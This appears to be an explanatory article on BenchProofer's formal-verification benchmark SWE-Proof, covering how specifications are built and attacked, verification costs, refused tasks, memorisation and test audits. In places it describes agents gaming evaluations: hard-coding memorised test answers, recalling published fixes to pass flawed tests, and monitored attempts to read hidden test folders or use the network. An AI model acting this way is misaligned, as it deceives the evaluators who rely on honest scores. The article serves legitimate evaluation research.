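Because the number could well be right, Ma and colleagues checked whether this restriction was arbitrary. They implemented the same behaviour in a real Django patch and ran the hidden tests. In three separate runs, the patch failed a test that allows only one database query. The restriction blocks every program that relies on such records, whereas extra postconditions against the two wrong programs that an earlier specification had accepted would still have allowed others.

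The verifier accepted one of the twenty programs, which clears the identifier first and restores it after a refusal. Its patch passed all 41 hidden tests, so the researchers classed it as a legitimate alternative. The verifier rejected eighteen others. Nagini could not translate the remaining program, which tried to forge the entitlement, so that attempt counts neither for nor against the specification.

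A program that verified but was wrong only on inputs the hidden tests miss would pass those tests and count as a legitimate alternative. The attacks can therefore find gaps in a specification most reliably where the hidden tests already cover the behaviour.

There were fewer attacks on the simpler specifications of the same task: nine under Velvet, seven under Lean and one under EARS. None succeeded. The Velvet version has no database, so an auditor cannot misuse a tally or attempt a second removal.

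### The cost of building and checking

The verifiers spend a total of 87 hours on proofs for the 23,482 candidate programs, an average of 13.3 seconds per program. That is about ten times the 8.4 hours needed to verify the specifications themselves. The slowest is a wrong program that Nagini took 46 minutes to reject, nearly as long as it takes to verify all 500 Velvet specifications for SWE-bench Verified.

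These figures assume that the checks run one after another, but the pipeline runs many at once. They also leave out the verifier calls made while the models were still drafting specifications, and Ma and colleagues give no times for the mutants or for the hundreds of millions of runs of real project code. The auditors wrote about 12,000 reports, but the accounting of construction work includes no price or token count for them. The cost of building a task therefore cannot be calculated, and the language models may well account for more of it than the provers.

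The researchers kept changing the checks during the five weeks of recorded construction, from mid-July to mid-August 2026. Each of the 48,227 recorded outcomes is labeled with the code that produced it, so they could tell which results were out of date. They redid 102 results after making a check stricter. The pipeline also uses these outcomes to determine afresh each time whether a version qualifies, instead of storing a permanent pass.

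The release includes the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, which can make later checks cheaper. Anyone who changes a specification can rerun the old attacks against it with just the verifier, and pay for a language model only to look for new ones.

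## The benchmarks BenchProofer built and the tasks it refused

SWE-Proof has two parts. The first covers SWE-bench Verified, and BenchProofer built all 500 of its tasks in all four backends. The second covers the 266 Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with much larger patches, and BenchProofer built 242 of them in all four. Ma and colleagues added the second part to test whether the pipeline works on tasks it was not designed around, so its 91% success rate is a better guide to how BenchProofer would perform on a new benchmark than the 100% on SWE-bench Verified.

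Reaching 100% took manual modelling for a few tasks because the specification language could not express the required behaviour. One of them involved a side effect that depends on when Python imports a module.

### The twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified

In this table, a task counts as having an axiom, or more than one modelled function, if that is true in at least one of the three formal backends.

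| Project | Purpose | Tasks | With an axiom | With more than one modelled function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 231 | 55 | 59 |
| SymPy | symbolic algebra | 75 | 31 | 28 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 44 | 12 | 22 |
| Matplotlib | plotting | 34 | 7 | 13 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 32 | 17 | 9 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 22 | 7 | 8 |
| xarray | labelled data tables | 22 | 6 | 7 |
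| pytest | software testing | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Pylint | checking code style | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Requests | web requests | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| seaborn | statistical plots | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flask | websites | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 500 | 150 | 158 |

Most fixes involve a single function. The projects differ in how often their proofs rely on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. More than half of the scikit-learn tasks use at least one, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Django tasks.

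How much code to model is a judgement call, even for small fixes. The three formal backends model the same number of functions in 364 tasks and different numbers in the other 136.

### Larger patches from SWE-bench Pro

Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro because leading models had little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified. In that older benchmark, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro leaves out tasks that need changes of ten lines or fewer. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 are public. Another 276 come from the private code of startups, and Scale keeps the remaining 858 private to check later whether models have been tuned to the public set.

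The benchmark includes tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. BenchProofer used the public Python tasks, a little over a third of the public set. They come from three projects: 96 from Ansible, which automates computer setup; 91 from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue; and 79 from the web browser qutebrowser. These programs spend much of their time starting processes, storing data and responding to users. Developers more often demonstrate verification tools on numerical code.

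| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines, mean | 14.3 | 145.5 |
| Changed lines, median | 7 | 73.5 |
| Changed files, mean | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Changed or added functions, mean | 2 | 9 |
| Length of issue text, median characters | 1,185 | 1,226 |
| Modelled functions per task, Nagini | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| Modelled functions per task, Velvet | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Modelled functions per task, Lean | 1.10 | 1.14 |
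| Axioms in the three formal backends | 347 | 69 |

SWE-bench Pro's patches are ten times larger, but its issue text is almost the same length. Ma and colleagues conclude that each task demands that much more code change for the same amount of stated intent. That probably exaggerates the difference, because they compare only the problem statements. For SWE-bench Pro, people also wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names of the classes and functions that the tests expect.

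The quality of these tasks is in doubt. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. At that rate, about 80 of the 266 Python tasks would be broken.

BenchProofer refused none of them for this reason. Its faithfulness auditors found no specification that disagreed with its issue, and only eleven SWE-bench Pro versions are marked as revealing more of the fix than the issue does. But OpenAI found conflicts between descriptions and tests, such as the one over spaces in an OpenLibrary task. Either the auditors miss some of these conflicts, or the specifications leave out the disputed details.

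### Finding the part of a patch that matters

The larger patches did not lead to larger specifications. The average number of modelled functions is slightly lower for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified under Nagini and Velvet, and slightly higher under Lean. The SWE-bench Pro averages cover all 266 tasks, including 22 that no formal backend could build. If those 22 contribute no functions, leaving them out raises the Nagini figure from 1.22 to 1.33, which is still below the 1.41 for SWE-bench Verified.

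Much of a large patch only carries a change through the rest of the project. Suppose developers give `clamp` an option to raise an error when a number is out of range, and twenty other functions have to pass that option along. The patch changes 21 functions, but the new behaviour is in `clamp`, so a specification of that function can describe it. Real SWE-bench Pro patches also contain routine updates and changes to test support code.

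The models that build a task have to find this core. They have access to the ground-truth patch and the hidden tests, and they check whether code could satisfy a draft specification and still fail one of the fail-to-pass tests. If it could, the specification is missing something the tests cover. In the `clamp` example, a specification that describes only one of the twenty callers would fail this check if a hidden test called `clamp` directly.

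Ma and colleagues consider this search the hard part of building tasks from large patches. That is plausible, because the finished specifications take little or no extra time to verify. However, they do not report how much effort the drafting took, so the claim rests on their experience of building the benchmark.

A specification built this way depends partly on the tests it is meant to improve on. For example, if one of the twenty callers of `clamp` fails to pass the option along and no hidden test uses that caller, the faulty patch satisfies the specification and passes the tests.

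This gap is probably wider in SWE-bench Pro. On average, a Nagini specification there models about one function for every seven that the patch changes or adds, compared with about two for every three in SWE-bench Verified. Agents given the formal specifications for SWE-bench Pro also resolved no more tasks than agents told only where to edit.

### Why BenchProofer refused 22 tasks

Nagini, Velvet and Lean all failed on the same 22 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Ten come from qutebrowser, seven from OpenLibrary and five from Ansible. Ma and colleagues sort them by cause:

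| What the patch changes | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names or locations of code | 16 | qutebrowser adds the prefix `cmd-` to the names of six commands |
| How a function is called | 2 | An Ansible function loses its `job_path` parameter |
| Internal data structures | 2 | OpenLibrary replaces a list with a tuple, which code cannot modify, and keeps the same contents |
| External side effects | 2 | Two Ansible components stop accepting a handle for standard input |

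One of the sixteen tasks in the first row concerns the qutebrowser function `parse_font_families`, which reads font names from text. The developers wrapped it in a new type, `FontFamilies`, but left its parsing loop unchanged. In a test, the old and new versions gave the same results on 200,000 generated inputs.

A specification might require the function to return the font names in the order they appear. The new code satisfies this requirement, but the old code contains the same loop, so it also verifies. BenchProofer must refuse any task whose old code verifies.

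Adding a stricter postcondition does not help, because the old and new versions return the same result for every input. Any specification of the results that rejects the old code also rejects the fix.

The hidden tests for such a task can still distinguish the old version from the new one, because they depend on a name, location or type that exists only after the change. If BenchProofer admitted the task, an agent could prove the old function correct, submit it unchanged and fail the hidden tests.

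This also helps explain how such tasks got into SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs took the benchmark's tasks from pairs of consecutive versions of a project. The change between the two versions had to fix a bug or add a feature, and come with new fail-to-pass tests. Moving a function is enough to meet the test requirement, because new tests that import the function from its new location fail on the old version with an import error. SWE-bench Verified tasks began as reported issues, which probably made pure reorganisation less common.

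The boundaries between the causes are blurry. The backends disagreed on what had changed in the Ansible task about standard input, and the researchers decided it was the number of arguments. Under that reading, the task belongs with the changes to how a function is called.

Ma and colleagues argue that these refusals come from a limit of the tasks, not the verifiers, because three different formal backends failed on the same ones. But all three backends describe computed values, so they would likely share this limit. A check that a class can be imported from a particular module would separate the old code from the new in many of these tasks, but it would be little more than an ordinary test.

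Some of the 22 patches do change behaviour. In one qutebrowser task, the old function returned true or false, while the new one accepts or rejects something as a side effect. The hidden test does not check this difference and fails on the old code only because the function takes different arguments. In the OpenLibrary task in the table, the patch also replaces a dictionary with a read-only one, so code that tries to modify it now gets an error. BenchProofer therefore needs both a change in behaviour and hidden tests that depend on the values the code computes.

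The release still includes the English (EARS) versions of the 22 tasks because EARS doesn't require anything to fail verification. BenchProofer rejected 68 versions, three for each of these tasks and one for each of two others. Those two tasks each ran into a limit of one backend, and users can still work with them in the other three.

### Applying the tool to another benchmark

A new benchmark needs a correct patch for each task and an environment in which the project and its tests run. Each patch must also change computed values in a way that the hidden tests check. Bug fixes usually do this, but reorganising code does not.

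By the same argument, a patch that only makes a function faster would also fail, because the old and new results are equal, unless the specification can count the operation that the patch saves. The Nagini specification of django-11179 does something similar by limiting the function to one removal statement.

About 8% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro failed this condition. The share would be much higher in a benchmark about refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Ma and colleagues warn that the excluded tasks are not a random sample of maintenance work, so an agent's score on SWE-Proof is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle the full range of work on these projects.

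A verifier must also be able to model the change. BenchProofer has not covered the 465 public SWE-bench Pro tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Lean and Velvet could in principle be used for them, since the models already rewrite each Python fix in another language before proving it. But the pipeline would have to translate the verified code into the project's language to compare it with the real project, and that translation is already the weakest step for Python.

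A verifier that works directly on the project's language avoids that translation, as Nagini does for Python. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus, which verifies Rust code directly. Amazon uses Verus to prove critical code correct, including key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, part of its cloud computing service. Adding Verus to BenchProofer would require a new backend with its own search for loopholes.

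Nobody appears to have published a BenchProofer version of another benchmark, or of tasks in a language other than Python, in the three weeks after Amazon Science presented the tool.

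## What a verified result guarantees

Ma and colleagues build every task in SWE-Proof, with its specification S and axioms A, to support one claim, which they call "Verify ⇒ Resolve". The claim is that if an implementation I, written in the language of a formal backend, verifies against S under A, and a Python patch P is equivalent to I in the project's real code, then P passes all the hidden tests.

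The proof shows that I is correct on every input that S permits. But the tests run P, and the verifier does not check that P is equivalent to I. For example, if I is a Lean version of `clamp` and P is a Python version in which somebody typed 0 instead of `lo`, the Lean proof is still valid even though the Python code is wrong.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The implementation meets the specification on every permitted input | Proof |
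| The specification describes what the issue asks for | Language-model auditors and 23,482 programs with known answers |
| The axioms are true of the unchanged functions | 25.7 million observations of the real functions |
| The reference implementation behaves like the ground-truth patch | Runs on about 188 million inputs and a step-by-step audit |
| An agent's patch behaves like the implementation the agent verified | A majority vote of three language models |

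Only the top row has a proof behind it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their claim "is not a proof".

### Three links the verifier does not check

Ma and colleagues think no formal guarantee is possible at three boundaries: between the issue and the specification, between an axiom and the function it describes, and between the implementation and the patch.

People write issues in English, often vaguely, so no proof can show that a specification matches the issue. The researchers treat the issue, the tests and the ground-truth patch together as evidence of what people wanted. Comparing the reference implementation with the real patch exposes many misreadings, but it does not catch a specification that omits a requirement, because the reference implementation still behaves correctly. To find the omission, an auditor has to think of a wrong program that meets the specification.

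An axiom can safely state less than a function guarantees, since the proof then holds for any function with that weaker property, but an axiom that states more can let the verifier accept faulty code. Suppose an axiom states that a function measuring the distance between two points always returns a positive number. The verifier will accept code that divides by the distance, and the code will crash when the points are identical. Random inputs would almost never include two identical points, so the pipeline also tests axioms on cases that a model chooses. A failed test shows that an axiom is false, but an axiom that passes every test could still be false.

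The evidence that the implementation matches the patch is weaker for an agent's answer than for the reference implementation. Three language models read the agent's implementation and patch, along with the specification and the issue, and vote on whether the two behave the same way. Ma and colleagues don't describe running the two on generated inputs at this stage. In eleven evaluation runs, the models rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions, all because the patch and the implementation behaved differently. All 24 had already passed the verifier and the hidden tests.

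The judges see only patches that pass the hidden tests, so the evaluation does not test the claim on the patches that could disprove it. In four runs under Nagini, Claude Opus 4.8 received the benchmark's specification and had to verify an implementation against it. Of the 2,000 submissions, 77 never reached the judges because they failed verification, the hidden tests or a screen for sham proofs. Ma and colleagues give no breakdown of the 77, but this setting requires a verified implementation for submission, so most of them probably verified and then failed the tests. If any patch that did so matched its implementation, it would be a counterexample to the claim, but nobody checked for one.

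In their discussion of limitations, Ma and colleagues list only two things to trust: the axioms and the match between implementation and patch. The guarantee also depends on the specification being strong enough to imply the hidden tests. The Velvet specification of django-11179 leaves out the database, but one hidden test allows only a single query. A patch that clears the identifier and returns the right count but sends a second query would fail that test.

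Whether this patch refutes the claim depends on what "equivalent" means. When Ma and colleagues audit a reference implementation, they require every step to correspond to a step in the patch, and an extra query would break that rule. The claim then survives, but only because a reader noticed the query, which the proof does not exclude.

### Comparison with other verified software

Ma and colleagues reply that such assumptions are normal. A verified operating-system kernel or compiler is also correct only under stated conditions. They add that they release the evidence for their own assumptions so that readers can challenge it.

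Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, not that the formal model matches the program or that the theorem expresses what people wanted. Their article, *The proof is in the spec*, was published in September 2026 by Runtime Verification, a formal verification company. It responds to a report by the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, who had Claude translate a software library into formal languages and fixed bugs this way. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the method for finding bugs.

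In one example, researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model wrote a formal version in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivial to prove. BenchProofer guards against this particular failure by checking for contradictory preconditions.

BenchProofer provides weaker evidence that the model matches the program. Tolmach and Klaus want a mechanical translator that follows a formal definition of the programming language, ideally with its own proof of correctness. CompCert, a verified C compiler, shows that this is possible. Its proof establishes that each translation rule is correct and extends the result to whole programs by induction. The boundary between implementation and patch is therefore a limit of BenchProofer's design, not of formal methods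 in general.

A mechanical translator also makes mistakes easier to repair, since correcting one rule corrects every program that uses it. In BenchProofer, a language model rewrites each fix separately, so correcting one rewrite does not correct the others. Tolmach and Klaus recommend an easier check, which is to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs. BenchProofer does this on a large scale, but as they note, such testing does not prove that the two are equivalent.

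All proofs rest on assumptions, but some assumptions have had more scrutiny than others. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, a verified kernel of about 8,700 lines of C whose specification took experts years. Language models wrote and audited the more than 2,200 formal versions of tasks in SWE-Proof within a few weeks.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they could not re-derive every version by hand. They report that the versions they inspected were correct, but not how many they inspected or how they chose them, so readers cannot estimate an error rate. Finding no faults in a random sample of 100 versions would put the rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

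Of the 500 Nagini specifications for SWE-bench Verified, 447 have also changed in at least one clause since Claude Opus 4.8 was evaluated on them. Ma and colleagues don't describe the changes. The agent's proofs hold for the old specifications, while the released admission records apply to the new ones.

### When the tests and the issue disagree

The models strengthen each specification until code that satisfies it should also pass the fail-to-pass tests. For that to hold, the specification must require everything the tests require, even if the issue doesn't mention it.

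scikit-learn-26194 is such a task. It concerns a function that computes an ROC curve, which shows how a classifier's true and false positives change as the threshold for a positive prediction falls. The curve starts at the point where the classifier predicts no positives, so the first threshold has to lie above every score. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the old code could return a first threshold of 1.9, so the issue proposed a cap of 1. The developers used infinity instead:

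```python
thresholds = np.r_[thresholds[0] + 1, thresholds]   # before
thresholds = np.r_[np.inf, thresholds]              # after
```

One hidden test expects exactly infinity, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.0. An agent that follows the issue returns 1.0 as the first threshold and fails.

The developers had a good reason, because the highest score in that test is 1.0 and the function counts a score equal to the threshold as positive. With a first threshold of 1.0, the classifier would predict a positive at the point where it should predict none. Still, a verified result on this task shows that the code does what the developers chose rather than what the issue requested.

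Ma and colleagues looked for a specification that would not reveal the answer. Requiring the first threshold to exceed all the others does not work, because the old code satisfies that. They decided against dropping such tasks, since this would remove the very cases in which a bug report describes the eventual fix badly. The 76 versions that they kept and marked as revealing the fix are spread unevenly across the backends:

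| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 17 | 37 | 11 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the differences to the languages, since one language may need a phrase that another can avoid. That does not explain the zero for EARS. They argue that any faithful specification of scikit-learn-26194 must name infinity, and this should also apply to an English specification like the EARS document. Either that document names infinity and should be marked, or it omits something the tests require.

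### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Issues and tests probably disagree more often than these marks suggest. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. OpenAI chose these from the benchmark's 500 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one.

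The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may contain flaws too, though probably at a lower rate, because models solved them more reliably. In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require code details that a correct solution doesn't need to have. In 26, they check behaviour that the description leaves out, and the remaining seven have other problems.

The tests for the Pylint task pylint-4551 are too strict about details. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails with an import error.

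BenchProofer's languages cannot express such a requirement about names. An agent could verify an implementation, write a Python patch that behaves identically, and still fail the hidden tests. This is a counterexample to the claim unless "equivalent" includes function names. In some evaluation settings, the agent is told which functions the fix touches, so it might learn the name that way.

In the SymPy task sympy-18199, the tests check more than the issue requires. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), and according to the issue, it misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers fixed this together with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. An agent that fixes only the problem in the issue therefore fails the tests. A specification strong enough to imply the tests would also reject that agent's code.

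An agent that receives such a specification at least learns what the tests require, which makes the task fairer. But if its score improves, part of the improvement comes from having information that was missing from the issue, rather than from formal proof.

BenchProofer's auditors reported no disagreement between a specification and its issue. Some of OpenAI's cases explain this, since a specification of pylint-4551 can match the issue perfectly while the tests require more. But language models may also miss faults that people find. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, investigator agents and engineers examined the same suspicious tasks. The agent-based process, in which a researcher made the final judgement, labelled 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers labelled 249. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written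 by other models.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop reporting scores on it. After the second audit, OpenAI also retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. BenchProofer builds on both benchmarks, and its proofs do not fix flaws in the original tasks.

### An agent that remembers the fix

Ma and colleagues argue that test suites are incomplete and increasingly vulnerable to memorisation, and that formal verification avoids both problems. Verification does protect against memorised tests. An agent that remembered the three tests of `clamp` could write a function that returns the expected answers for those inputs and nonsense for all others. The function would pass the tests, but the verifier would reject it.

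An agent that remembers the published fix can pass both the hidden tests and the verification. The ground-truth patch passes the tests, and BenchProofer requires that an implementation mirroring the patch verifies. The agent still has to write that implementation and help the verifier complete the proof, so recall alone is not always enough, but it doesn't have to work out what was wrong with the code.

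There is good evidence that models have memorized these fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the issue and the patch for one Django task from its identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code changed in an Astropy task.

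Memory can also help a model pass a flawed test. In django-14725 the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, and expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. A programmer who knew only the issue would have had little chance of passing the tests.

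OpenAI did not test Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the BenchProofer evaluation. To prevent the model from looking up the answers, Ma and colleagues deleted the later history of each project, kept the hidden tests out of the agent's environment and removed developers' comments that might contain the fix. These steps do not affect what the model learned in training, and the researchers report no test of whether it remembered the fixes.

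A single run also can't show whether a model remembered a patch or worked it out. On django-11179, the model read the relevant code once and then wrote the developers' patch byte for byte. It may have remembered the patch, but it could also have worked it out, because the issue names the line to change and the general deletion route contains the same statement further down.

### What publishing the specifications does

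Future models will have more to memorise because the release includes each task's specification, a verified implementation, a proof and a map from the implementation to the patch. Ma and colleagues warn that the collection is small enough to memorise and public enough for developers to collect as training data. They advise against training a model on it and then reporting the model's score on it, and ask anyone whose training data includes it to say so.

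Publishing SWE-Proof does the most damage in settings where an agent must write its own specification. Until now, a model could have memorised a fix from GitHub, but nobody had written a formal specification of it. A model trained on SWE-Proof may reproduce a good specification without working out what the issue requires. The auditors would have no reason to reject it, because they judge only whether the specification is right. Memorised specifications matter less in settings that give the agent the specification, although the published implementations and proofs still reveal the answer.

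OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find and remove benchmark data before training. It also recommends writing new tasks privately, and BenchProofer could help with this because a company could run it on unpublished code and keep the results to itself. But outsiders could not then check the specifications, axioms and failed attacks, and Ma and colleagues defend their unproved assumptions on the grounds that outsiders can check these.

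## How many patches pass the tests and still fail a stricter check

Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a specification or a verifier. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 425 tasks. A language model acting as an auditor then wrote new tests aimed at each of these passing patches, and 134 of the 425 patches failed a new test that the developers' own patch passed.

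### How the model worked and what it could see

The agent runs in a simple loop in which the model sends a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it submits a patch. In the unaided baseline, it can only run shell commands and submit. Other settings add a verifier, the names of the functions to change, or a finished specification. The researchers left out planners, memory and other additions that might raise the scores, so that differences between settings would come from the information the model received.

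As in the original benchmark, the model has no access to the hidden tests or the ground-truth patch. Each attempt may take up to 250 steps. Baseline attempts averaged about 16, and only 25 of the 53,500 attempts in the whole evaluation reached the limit, so failures rarely came from running out of steps.

A program also searched the record of every attempt for signs of cheating, such as reading a hidden test or using the network. It raised 818 serious alarms across 332 attempts. Of these, 708 were searches of a folder that did not exist in the agent's container, 90 involved network commands, and 20 came from the model adding its own test to an existing test file. The researchers excluded no attempts for cheating.

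They ran the baseline four times and got 85.0%, 86.0%, 84.4% and 84.8%. The model solved 395 tasks in every run and 51 in none, while the other 54 varied from run to run. Across the four runs, it solved an average of 93% of the tasks the benchmark labels as taking under fifteen minutes and 61% of those labelled one to four hours.

All the published scores are for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The researchers apparently also tested a second model, because their cost accounts list 107 runs of 500 tasks each, the Claude Opus 4.8 results cover only 47 of those runs, and the appendix refers to "both models".

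### From 425 patches to 291

For each patch that passed the hidden tests, the auditor received the issue, the hidden tests, BenchProofer's specification and a copy of the project with the agent's patch applied. It had to find an input that the patch handled incorrectly and write a test for it. The new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the ground-truth patch passed it.

Suppose an agent had submitted the faulty `clamp`, which compares x with 0 instead of with lo. The auditor could write this test:

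```python
clamp(2, 5, 10) == 5
```

The faulty version returns 2 and the correct one returns 5, so the test counts and the patch no longer counts as passing. The auditor might write another test requiring `clamp(7, 10, 5)` to raise an error, because 10 to 5 is not a sensible range. The correct version does not raise one either, so this test would not count. An auditor therefore cannot fail a patch by making up a requirement that the developers' code does not meet.

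If the search is inconclusive, the patch still counts as a pass. The audit can only lower a score, because it excludes the 75 patches that failed the hidden tests.

The pass rate fell from 85.0% (425 of 500 tasks) to 58.2% (291 tasks). The audit overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues write that it overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, and say a quarter in their abstract, but both figures mistakenly divide by all 500 tasks. With only 425 passing patches, sampling error alone means the share could be anywhere from about 27% to 36%.

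No verifier checked these patches, although the abstract introduces the result with the words "verification catches what tests miss". The specification may have helped the auditor decide where to look, but each verdict came from running an ordinary test on two versions of the code. The experiment therefore shows that more testing finds more faults. The researchers did not run the same audit on patches with a verified implementation, so it is unknown how many of those would fail it.

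The appendix is inconsistent about this experiment. One passage, probably left over from an earlier draft, states that nobody has run the audit on the baseline, although two tables include that audit. The appendix also reports that when the model wrote requirements in English before fixing the bug, the audit overturned 122 of 421 passing patches (29%). Results elsewhere in the paper imply 135 (32%). Both shares are close to the baseline's, which makes the baseline figure less likely to be a fluke. But the 13-patch gap is unexplained, and the researchers audited the baseline only once, so the exact count should be treated with some caution.

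### When a difference from the developers' patch is a bug

A test that counts in the audit shows that two patches behave differently, but the agent's patch may still be correct, because the issue may allow both behaviours.

An agent could write `clamp` with the two comparisons in the opposite order:

```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x > hi:
        return hi
    if x < lo:
        return lo
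    return x
```

This gives the same answer as the original for every sensible range, but `clamp(7, 10, 5)` returns 5 here and 10 in the original. A test that expects 10 would satisfy both of the audit's conditions, even though nobody specified an answer for a backwards range.

The specification offers some protection, because its precondition excludes such ranges and the auditor is told to find violations of the specification. Ma and colleagues also have a category for tests that check something the task does not require. But the only checks they describe are the two runs of the test, which cannot distinguish a requirement from something the developers' code happens to do. An agent could even lose credit for handling an unusual input better than the developers' code did.

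In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed how 33 studies and benchmarks decide whether a patch is correct. They consider a difference from a reference patch the strongest evidence of a fault when the task permits the input and the expected result follows from the requirement. If either is in doubt, they say, someone has to look more closely. They point to an earlier study, PatchDiff, that searched for differences automatically, then had people inspect them and allowed "uncertain" as a verdict. Ma and colleagues report no such human inspection of the 134 overturned patches and print none of them, so readers cannot judge how many contain real bugs.

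A patch that failed the hidden tests in another setting shows how difficult the judgement can be. The task, django-16667, was to fix the date form that crashed on very large years. The form already had code to handle impossible dates, such as 30 February, and Claude Opus 4.8 extended that code to catch the new error. This stopped the crash. For the year in the bug report, the form's code now returned "1234567821345678-1-1", whereas with the developers' patch it returns "0-0-0".

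The hidden tests require "0-0-0", so this patch failed them and was never audited. If they had checked only that the crash was gone, an auditor could have overturned the patch with either of two tests. One would require the exact text "0-0-0". Failing it would be weak evidence of a bug, because another invalid date might have worked just as well. The other would check that the form tells the user the date is invalid, which most people would expect, so failing it would be good evidence. The audit would treat both failures alike.

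The 58.2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of tasks the model solved correctly. Some of the 134 overturned patches may be acceptable, and some of the 291 patches that passed both checks probably contain faults that the auditor missed. A few of the 75 patches that failed the hidden tests may be correct, since OpenAI found in its audit that some of this benchmark's tests reject working solutions.

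### The larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 242 SWE-bench Pro tasks that BenchProofer could build in all four backends. The baseline passed the hidden tests on 148 of the 242 tasks (61.2%), and 42 (17.4%) remained after the audit. The audit therefore overturned 106 of the 148 passing patches, or 72%.

The researchers think the hidden tests of these larger tasks cover a smaller part of the changed behaviour, which is probably one reason for the difference. But these tasks also need much larger patches, so two good solutions can differ harmlessly in many more places. For example, two programmers adding a new command may word its error messages differently or treat an empty input differently. The published figures don't distinguish such choices from bugs, so the 72% is harder to interpret than the 31.5%.

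### Earlier audits of the hidden tests

Some incorrect patches pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains. A patch that breaks something covered by another test file in the same project can still pass. The study also describes a patch for the SymPy task sympy-22714 that passes but doesn't raise an exception where the developers' patch correctly does.

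In 2024, an audit called SWE-Bench+ examined solutions that the original SWE-bench had accepted and, according to Amrollahi and colleagues, flagged 55.36% of them as suspicious. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because SWE-Bench+ also looked for issues whose text gave away the solution.

A later project, UTBoost, used language models to write additional tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that UTBoost exposed 345 wrong patches in SWE-bench but strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* introduces a more aggressive method, which strengthened the tests for 251 tasks.

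The method first looks for code that the existing tests never run. A language model writes tests from the issue and the developers' patch, and revises any that depend on incidental details such as the exact wording of an error message. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes more tests for any that remain untested.

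A test can run a line of code without detecting a wrong result, so the method next checks the new tests themselves. A model writes altered versions of the developers' patch that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the developers' patch. The model then adds a test to reject any version that behaves differently but passes the new tests, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent version. Loosening these tests addresses the problem of harmless differences, although the models' votes can be wrong.

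Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. On average, the 30 agents lost 14.6 points.

| Audit | Tasks | Passing patches | Rejected | Share | Who the new tests target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
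| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% | all agents alike |
| Ma and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 425 | 134 | 31.5% | one particular patch |
| Ma and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, Python | 148 | 106 | 71.6% | one particular patch |

The two audits of SWE-bench Verified covered different agents, but their methods probably explain much of the gap between their results. An auditor who can study a particular patch should find more of its faults than a fixed set of tests would, but also more harmless differences. Ma and colleagues describe no step for loosening tests that are too strict.

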